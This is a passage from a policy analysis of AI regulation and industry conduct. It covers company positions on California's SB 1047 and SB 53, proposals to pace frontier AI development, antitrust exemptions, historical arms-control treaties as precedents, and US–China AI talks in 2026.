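A leader could also do more safety research without slowing its capabilities research if it took the compute from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the model, a laboratory divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits both the loss to customers and the delay to each new level of capability.

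Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also lengthens the time spent at each dangerous level and makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that taking compute from customers instead sacrifices less if finishing the dangerous period would raise the value of AI services enough. Otherwise, taking it from capabilities research sacrifices less.

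With Gan's standard settings, early safety research that customers pay for lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The best rule tested that also slowed capabilities lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on Gan's assumption about how much extra compute improves safety, which nobody has measured at this scale.

This approach would leave the leader's dates for new capabilities unchanged, so it would need neither a long lead nor China's agreement. It would instead reduce the leader's sales. If customers had been using half of the leader's compute, and the leader had to move a tenth of its total compute from customers to safety, it would have a fifth less compute for customers. Competitors outside the rule could take the business it turned away.

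## Company conduct: who backed which rule, and what that shows

Developers usually know better than outsiders how a rule would affect them, so the side they take is evidence of whom they expect it to hurt. If safety rules entrench leaders, leaders should back them and followers should oppose them. In California in 2024, the companies did nearly the opposite. The debate about slowing down in late 2026 fits the prediction better, though several companies are still exceptions.

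### SB 1047: most leaders against, one follower in favour

SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster.

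| Company | Standing in August 2024 | Position on the bill | As the theory predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader, with the most revenue from AI models | Against | No |
| Google | Large incumbent near the frontier | Against | No |
| Anthropic | Near the frontier, with much less revenue | Cautiously in favour after amendments | Partly |
| Meta | Follower that published its models' weights | Against | Yes |
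| xAI | Follower | Its owner, Elon Musk, in favour | No |

OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with such risks instead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that Altman had told Congress fifteen months earlier that regulation was "essential". It concludes that companies stop supporting regulation once someone writes a specific rule.

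The institute also accuses Anthropic of wavering. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only with changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. This hedging is less informative than the changes Anthropic requested, which were to drop a new state agency and most penalties for developers that had not yet caused any harm. Those changes would have made the bill easier for every covered developer without shifting costs to smaller ones.

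Musk wrote that California should probably pass the bill, although it would soon have covered his own company. He had started xAI only the year before, and its Grok 3 model exceeded the bill's compute threshold six months after his endorsement. He may have hoped the bill would slow OpenAI, which he was suing.

This record makes sense if the bill put most of its costs on leaders, as its thresholds suggest, but is hard to reconcile with a bill that protected them. However, much of the dispute was about liability for disasters, so we can learn little from the companies' opposition about rules that only require reports.

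The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also opposed SB 1047, although it exempted nearly every start-up they fund. Their best argument was that if Meta were held responsible for what other people did with its open-weight models, it might stop publishing them, and start-ups that built on those models would lose them. Suppose a start-up spends $1 million a year running an open-weight model and would have to pay $3 million for a closed one. Switching would cost it an extra $2 million a year, nearly five times Rinehart's highest estimate for complying with New York's law, even though SB 1047 would not apply to it. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can check whether Meta would have stopped publishing its models.

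### SB 53: support that cost little

In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, introduced SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish what they do about catastrophic risk. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to let companies comply by following European or federal arrangements instead. Meta called the bill a step towards balanced regulation but said it could be improved.

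OpenAI earned more than Anthropic at the time, so a fixed cost would have taken a smaller share of OpenAI's revenue. That made OpenAI the more likely of the two to back SB 53 as a way to burden smaller rivals. But Anthropic had published a safety framework since 2023, and the law mainly required it to keep doing so. Karpf makes the same objection to Anthropic's policy proposals in general, arguing that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Already meeting a requirement does give Anthropic an advantage, but for a reporting law that advantage is probably worth less than a million dollars a year.

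Andreessen Horowitz objected to state laws partly because small companies cannot keep track of fifty different ones. Exemptions only partly solve this problem, because a start-up may have to pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt. At $5,000 a state, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend $250,000, or 1.25% of its revenue, to check all fifty laws.

Both sides have spent far more on elections than SB 53 could cost them. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules on AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. These sums are too large to be about a reporting duty alone, so both sides were probably thinking of stricter laws to come.

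### Who wants to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. It says that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. The signatures did not commit any company to anything. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan; and John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a much smaller developer.

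Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September 12 call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings about AI irresponsible. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel. This split between the three leaders and a small developer finally seems to fit the theory.

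But companies at any rank could support pacing out of self-interest. Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, is a follower, and slower progress at the frontier would give it time to catch up. OpenAI would also gain time if, as Karpf thinks, Anthropic is beating it. Huang's opposition has little to do with rank, since Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone and would lose sales if developers needed fewer of them.

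Gomez's position is the hardest to explain by his company's place in the AI race. If only the leaders slow down, Cohere gets a chance to catch up without giving anything up. A follower has reason to object only if it expects the rules to apply to it too, or expects its competitors to control them. Gomez objects for the second reason. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but disputes who writes them and whose interests they protect.

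The leaders have also disagreed about open-weight models. In July, Huang published an open letter supporting their release, and more than 50 organisations signed it within days. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed alongside Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, and that Anthropic was the main exception. The fact that OpenAI and Google signed suggests that the leaders are not united in wanting to shut out open-weight developers. However, the letter also asked for legal measures against the distillation of American models, which both companies would welcome. Anthropic may not have signed because it fears releases that nobody can reverse, or because it has an interest in selling closed models.

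### The White House Accord and the planned standards body

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and will also form internal safety teams, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the September 29 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January.

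The six signatories are not all leading AI developers. Meta and SpaceX are behind the frontier, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and the Chinese developers are not signatories. For now, companies that haven't signed have fewer duties. They could be at a disadvantage later if federal agencies bought only from signatories, or if Congress turned standards that suited the six into law. Nvidia joined even though Huang had dismissed the alarm about AI two weeks before the Accord, so a voluntary commitment is weak evidence of what a company believes.

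Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. Hassabis proposed the idea in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, using as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would classify a model as frontier by its scores on benchmarks that the body updated regularly. Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass this review before anyone could deploy it in the United States, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if necessary.

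The proposal would exempt models behind the frontier, and Hassabis mentions start-ups and universities as the likely beneficiaries. If the body kept raising its benchmarks, they would work like a threshold that moves with the frontier, based on capability instead of compute. But the proposal has no exemption for low revenue, so an efficient start-up that reached the frontier with $20 million in sales would face the same review as Google.

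Hassabis said in July that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed with him "at a high level", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but they disagreed about the watchdog's powers. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency to have the power to block releases from the agency's first day, while Hassabis preferred to start with voluntary reviews. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint body even before Amodei's September essay, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported.

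Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to open a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. Under the plan Fortune (2026) described in July, the SEC would have supervised it. By late September the companies were going ahead without any government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the original plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support within the administration. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on a standards body with the other two companies, but the details come from unnamed sources.

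The lack of government oversight matters to followers. Stockbrokers generally have to join FINRA to deal with the public, and the SEC reviews FINRA's rules. A private AI body could not force Cohere to join, but nobody in government would review its rules. Cohere could ignore the body until banks or insurers began to ask for the body's certificate, and would then have to pass a test that three of its competitors had written.

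In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez gives a precedent from credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC recognised three credit-rating agencies for use in its capital rules and published no criteria by which others could qualify. There were still three 25 years later, because mergers had offset the few more that the SEC recognised in between. Those three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. This is a better warning about auditors than about developers, because official recognition protected the agencies from competition but not the companies whose bonds they rated. The leading AI developers would gain a similar advantage only if certified auditors treated them better than other developers.

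A closer precedent is a dispute about electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the private association that writes the national electrical code and vote against approving plastic conduit. The steel makers won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that one of them was not immune from antitrust liability for this. Antitrust law was the plastic manufacturer's only real protection, and AI companies now want to relax it.

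### Permission to slow down together

An agreement between competitors to produce less is normally illegal in the United States, and an agreement to delay better models might count as one. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the companies want to protect their own position. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose another way to organise safety talks.

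U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on July 23. The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information about serious AI risks, including theft, distillation by hostile countries, and loss of control. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI to reduce those risks. Before doing so, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, but they would not have to wait for its approval.

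The bill has some safeguards. If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose played at most an insubstantial part. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. However, the clause that rules out price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets applies only to sharing information, and the bill relies on the purpose test for agreements to slow down.

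Suppose the leaders agreed to deny access to their best models to any company without a certificate from their standards body. They could call this a limit on the use of AI to reduce risk. A court might well reject that defence, but the excluded company would first have to find out about the agreement, and the bill keeps the notices secret. Extending the clause on boycotts to both kinds of cooperation would easily close this gap.

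The sponsors describe the bill more narrowly. Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) concentrates on distillation and refers to delaying the deployment of "high-risk AI models", although the bill's text also covers the development and training of other models. Google is the only frontier developer on the sponsors' list of supporters, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not necessarily oppose the bill. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker's entry, lists no action since the bill was introduced. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

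### Why a slowdown could pay

A joint slowdown could make the leaders richer. Suppose three companies each spend $20 billion a year on research, half of it only to keep up with the other two. If all three cut that half, each would save $10 billion a year and none would lose its place. Their customers would wait longer for better models, so a slowdown that leaves the leaders' relative positions unchanged can look just like a cartel.

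Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best way to attract investors. Anthropic has a practical reason to care about this because it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

Such a cartel would not last long if outsiders kept developing their models. The best open-weight model is about three months behind, so customers could soon switch to something just as good. The leaders would need to hold back their followers too. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the leaders want to stop competing with one another and to get protection from China. Amodei's support for restrictions on China fits that reading.

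It also fits a sincere fear of AI. Someone who wanted a slowdown purely for safety would have to restrain Chinese developers as well, since a rival that kept racing could build the same dangerous systems. The two motives lead to almost the same policies, so observers cannot tell them apart from the policies alone.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word because the big companies created the rules themselves. This is close to Stigler's original claim that industries acquire regulation. Carney's account fits the standards body well, but not SB 1047, which OpenAI and Google opposed.

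### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic's best reply to its critics is that it has accepted some burdens alone. One is its commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and he wants governments to require other frontier companies to admit outside evaluators too.

Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power only because the law puts them inside banks, while Anthropic can withdraw access from the evaluators it invites whenever it chooses. He has also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so badly paid evaluators would soon apply to work there. Well-paid evaluators would depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company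 collapsed. A public agency that hired and paid the evaluators would remove much of this conflict of interest, and Karpf prefers stronger government enforcement in general.

A rule requiring every company to accept evaluators could also favour Anthropic. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, a fixed cost that is easiest for the largest companies to bear. The main drawback for Anthropic is that the evaluators would see its faults and report its incidents.

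Anthropic's 14-day waiting period and six-week training delay are more expensive than complying with New York's law. If being first is worth $300 million a month, the figure used for the hypothetical leader whose release a regulator delayed, losing six weeks of the lead costs about $420 million. That is a thousand times Rinehart's highest estimate for complying with the law. The true cost may be far lower, since Anthropic's research continues during the delay and a reputation for caution may help it win customers and investors.

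Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they hinder the company. If Amodei is right that companies can slow down together without losing any commercial advantage, then only the steps that Anthropic takes alone, and not his support for coordination, can count as sacrifices.

### Telling sincerity from self-interest

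The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar puzzle in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported the same laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. In the debate about AI, the AI Futures Project has no models to sell, yet it wants a longer slowdown than Amodei does. The leaders did not invent the case for slowing down, even if they profit from it. A single company can also support a rule both because it thinks the rule is right and because it benefits from it.

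A company's support for a rule is evidence of its motive only if a company with a different motive would have been less likely to support it. Suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or purely self-interested, and that a sincere leader backs a useful safety rule 90% of the time. If the rule also helps the leader, a self-interested leader backs it just as often, so the observer learns nothing about the leader's motive from its support. If the rule hurts the leader more than its rivals, a self-interested leader might back it only 10% of the time. Support then raises the chance that the leader is sincere from 50% to 90%. If good publicity would lead a self-interested leader to back that same rule 45% of the time, the chance rises only to 67%.

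By this standard, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 shows very little, because the law put almost no burden on it. Its support for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days shows more, because that rule would hold back companies with frontier models and give followers time to catch up. But the rule would affect Anthropic and OpenAI in much the same way, so supporting it is no evidence that Anthropic would give up its place to OpenAI. The six-week delay is some evidence of that, since OpenAI has not had to match it. Stan reports that Altman has told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down too. His promise will become evidence once outsiders can see what OpenAI gives up to keep it.

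Consistency also helps show a company's motives, if its rank has changed in the meantime. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported pacing in 2026. Anthropic has moved steadily towards stricter rules, but it has also moved into first place, so either growing alarm or growing self-interest would explain the change. A clearer test would come if a competitor overtook Anthropic before its training delay ended in January, because a company that cared only about its position would then have a strong reason to start training early.

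## Case studies: treaties between unequal powers and the US–China talks

Anthropic can delay its own training, and Congress may let American companies slow down together, but neither step restrains a Chinese developer. That would take an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, one of which is behind in AI. Unequal powers have signed agreements before, with terms ranging from a fixed ratio of battleships to a fund that paid poorer countries to comply.

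| Treaty | Who was ahead | What the terms did to the gap | What the weaker parties did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States | Fixed it as a ratio | All signed, but Japan left in 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Made it harder to close | France and China refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five nuclear powers | Made it permanent in law, with compensation | Nearly all joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel did not |
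| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Industrial countries | Let poorer countries catch up for ten years | China and India joined once there was a fund |

### A fixed ratio of battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan therefore accepted 60% of the American total.

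The ratio probably left Japan closer to the United States in naval strength than a building race would have. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap about 846,000 tons of American ships, many of them unfinished, and asked Japan to scrap about 449,000. The Japanese government was already spending about a third of its budget on the navy. Its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, thought that a country with so much less industry than the United States would do better with a ratio than without one.

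Japanese naval planners had wanted a fleet 70% the size of the American one. They estimated that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would have to be 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. By that estimate, the American fleet would be too small to attack if Japan had 70%, since it would be only 1.43 times the size of Japan's, but large enough if Japan had 60%, which would make it 1.67 times the size.

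American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60%. In return for Japan's agreement, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on most of their possessions in the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Guam. Without strong bases nearby, the larger American fleet threatened Japan less.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships and split the Japanese navy. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and left two years later, after failing to win equal limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the exit to political change in Japan. *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), by the historian Sadao Asada, traces it to naval officers who had opposed the ratio from the start. Both explanations can be right, since the political change gave those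 officers more power. Japan joined the treaty despite its unequal limits, but those limits gave the treaty's opponents a lasting grievance.

### A test ban that came too early for two countries

The Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests. By the time it was signed, the United States had carried out more than 300 tests and the Soviet Union more than 200. France had carried out fewer than ten, and China none.

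The test ban did little to hold back the leaders, because they could keep testing underground. The United States alone conducted about 700 more underground tests. France had also tested underground, in Algeria, but it later developed its hydrogen bomb with explosions over the Pacific. President Kennedy offered France help with its weapons if it signed, but President de Gaulle declined. China's government called the treaty a fraud that protected a nuclear monopoly, and exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

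More than a hundred countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but most of them had no weapons programme and gave up nothing. France and China never joined. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980, after both had developed hydrogen bombs.

A freeze on large AI training runs could face the same objection. If the leader has already done the runs it needs and can continue by permitted means, a follower that still needs such runs gives up far more by signing.

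### Second-class status, with compensation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most openly unequal of the four. It limits nuclear-weapon status to countries that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, so a latecomer can never qualify. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV promises them access to civil nuclear technology. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986, and has about 12,000 now.

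About 190 countries have joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed out, and India calls it discriminatory. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. France and China had refused the test ban, but they objected much less to this treaty, whose unequal terms favoured them, and joined in 1992 as recognised nuclear powers.

West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American military protection made it less dangerous for them to go without the weapons. They worried more that inspectors would pass their nuclear industries' secrets to competitors. In December 1967, President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to the same inspectors, although the treaty would not require it, and Britain made a similar offer.

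This treaty is therefore a better precedent for American allies that are behind in AI, such as Japan, than for China. The United States can offer to protect its allies from the consequences of being behind, but it can hardly offer to protect China from the United States.

### A grace period and a fund

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as those once common in refrigerators. Its 1987 text let developing countries delay the cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. China and India still stayed out. They expected to need many more refrigerators, and Western companies controlled much of the technology for making substitutes.

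Their refusal mattered because, with about 1.9 billion people between them, they could have used up to 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986, without passing the limit.

In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to a fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also barred members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, so developing countries that joined gained both funding and access to that trade. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

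The rich countries were willing to be generous because Indian refrigerators did not threaten them. US officials would view a fund that paid for Chinese AI research very differently.

### What four cases cannot prove

Followers seem to accept unequal terms more readily when they get something in return, but four chosen cases cannot establish that. All four negotiations produced a treaty, while in others the weaker side rejected the terms before there was anything to sign. In 1946, for example, the Soviet Union turned down the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have kept its atomic bombs until international controls were working.

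The four treaties also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. The Montreal Protocol offered the most generous compensation, but it was also the only one that did not concern weapons. Either fact could explain why every country joined.

Even within one treaty, the size of the gap doesn't predict who stays. France had only a third of the American tonnage, much less than Japan, yet it signed the next naval treaty in 1936. However, France may have signed because that treaty had dropped the unequal ratios.

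A battleship took years to build, so a navy that fell behind had time to respond. None of the four treaties dealt with rivals only a few months apart in a technology that might speed up its own development.

### Why inspections can be too revealing

Rivals may refuse even a deal that suits them both if checking compliance is dangerous. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Each side needs to see enough to know that the other is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a war or an arms race. The arms races they study, involving Iraq, the Cold War superpowers, and the great powers between the world wars, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

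In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. A deal without inspections can hold if, leaving aside the discounting of future gains,

chance of exposure × joint gain from the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from the new weapon − cost of trying.

Suppose a secret programme costs 1 unit a year and has a 10% chance of succeeding each year. Success would be worth 60, so the expected gain from a year's attempt is 5 after subtracting the cost. If the deal saves the two sides 10 between them, the chance of exposure must be at least 50% to deter cheating. Success always exposes the programme, because a new weapon soon becomes known, so spies and satellites must catch at least 44% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If the weapon were worth 100, they would have to catch 89%.

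If spies and satellites can't detect cheating well enough, the two sides need inspections. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible. In practice inspections reveal more, so a deal is possible only if the least inspection that would deter cheating is still safe for the inspected country.

The naval treaties covered battleships but not aircraft because battleships could be monitored without inspections. Navies built them in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could count them. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors inside it could tell. Britain opposed such inspections because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, and the United States feared they would reveal too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

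Iraq is the most tragic of the cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces. The inspectors needed to search the palaces for weapons, but what they saw there could also have helped the United States, which was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction to mean he was hiding weapons.

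The superpowers worked around the problem in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

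### Compute reporting between rivals

Compute resembles both battleships and aircraft. Satellites can find a data centre with 100,000 chips because the building and its power supply are large, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Rivals could therefore check a limit on very large data centres partly from outside, although chips spread over many small sites would be harder to find. Checking a cap on the share of compute used for research would require someone inside the data centres.

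*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a further difficulty with technology that has both civilian and military uses. States may want to stop a costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. A ban on all large data centres would be the simplest rule to inspect, but also the most expensive for both economies.

Inspections would threaten the two sides in different ways. An American company that showed Chinese inspectors how it divides its compute would reveal which lines of research it thinks are promising, and perhaps how to steal the results. A Chinese company could be harmed by disclosing how many chips it has. Suppose it has 100,000 chips and obtained 30,000 of them despite American export controls. Reporting only 70,000 would break the agreement from the start, but if it reports all 100,000, American officials can work out that some came through channels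 they have not yet closed.

Export controls could therefore make an agreement harder to check, whether or not they make China less willing to sign. Like Iraq, China would be opening its facilities to a country that was already trying to weaken it.

A modern version of the missile sensor might report only whether a company was above or below its cap. The two governments could also use a third party that kept everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman caution that both sides would have to trust the third party, and that the United States reportedly infiltrated UN inspections in Iraq. Johnson's 1967 offer suggests that the leader could also accept the same inspections first.

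### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The talks so far have dealt with easier matters. When President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

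The details remain vague. American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the account from China's state news agency, calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

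These terms barely change the two countries' relative position. Warning a rival about a runaway AI agent uses no compute and delays no model, though it might reveal an embarrassing failure. The channel is therefore easy to accept, so it is weak evidence that the two governments could agree on something that slowed them down.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, immediately warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan). Ten days before the visit, Trump had said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

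By November Trump was a little more open to rules. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, provided that they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, as Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported. He added that China had no such restrictions. That is wrong as a general statement, because China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since August 2023, though those rules largely concern chatbots' output and do not cap research.

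Trump's condition is that the US not fall far behind China. It does not require any particular speed of progress, so it does not rule out a slowdown that binds both countries. His remarks in September went further, calling for the US to keep its lead.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

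Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to see how each country's weapons are commanded. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this is the kind of inspection countries would find least acceptable. Both countries could also keep the promise while building more capable models as fast as possible.

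### China's objections

China has objected to the American lead in AI for years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The coercive measures plainly include American export controls, which stop China from buying the most advanced AI chips. China made much the same complaint about the 1963 test ban, saying that the leading countries were presenting a monopoly as a safety measure.

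Xi was more tactful in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *China's Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit* (2026) reported that he opposed "protectionism" in a speech on November 18, soon after Washington had announced further limits on China's access to chips. He did not mention export controls, Nvidia or the United States, an analyst noted in Kurtenbach and Castillo's *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade* (2026).

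The new limits covered remote access, in which a Chinese company rents advanced chips that stay in another country. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes experts who said the limits closed a loophole that had given access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips. China still agreed to the statement on human control that week, if Bessent's account is right. If so, new export controls don't stop China from making promises that require little of it, but this case doesn't show whether it would accept one that demanded much more.

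### Can a slowdown with export controls attract China?

Many American supporters of pacing want to keep the controls, and some want to tighten them, because without its advantage in compute the United States would have less room to slow down and less reason to sign.

Controls might also make an agreement more attractive to China by leaving it worse off without one. A country that expects to fall further behind in a race has more reason to accept its present place. This was Katō's reasoning in 1922, and it persuaded Japan to sign. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) finds that successful limits on arms have often served disarmament, stability and one side's advantage at once, so an American wish to stay ahead need not prevent a deal.

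Opponents answer that China would give up its chance to catch up and get only a lower risk of disaster in return. Salib expects China to refuse permanent second place, and the Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times already regard American pacing proposals as containment. In three of the four treaties, the weaker parties got unfortified islands, civil nuclear technology or money on top of the shared benefit. The test ban's general terms offered France and China no such extras, and they stayed out. Even the naval bargain broke down once Japan's government no longer accepted Katō's reasoning.

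The effect of export controls on negotiations depends largely on whether the two sides agree about how well the controls work. In the earlier example of a race, the leader had a 70% chance of winning without an agreement, and an agreement cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. The follower then accepted any agreement that left the leader's chance below about 73%. If both sides believe that export controls raise the leader's chance without an agreement to 80%, the follower accepts any agreement that leaves the leader's chance below about 82%, so the controls have made it willing to accept a smaller chance of winning.

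But Beijing may expect Chinese chipmakers to make the controls useless. If Beijing still puts the leader's chance at 70%, it refuses anything above 73%, while Washington insists on at least 71%, so a deal is possible. If Beijing puts the chance at 65%, no agreement satisfies both. Controls can therefore strengthen the leader's bargaining position and still prevent a deal, because nobody knows how quickly Chinese chipmaking will improve.

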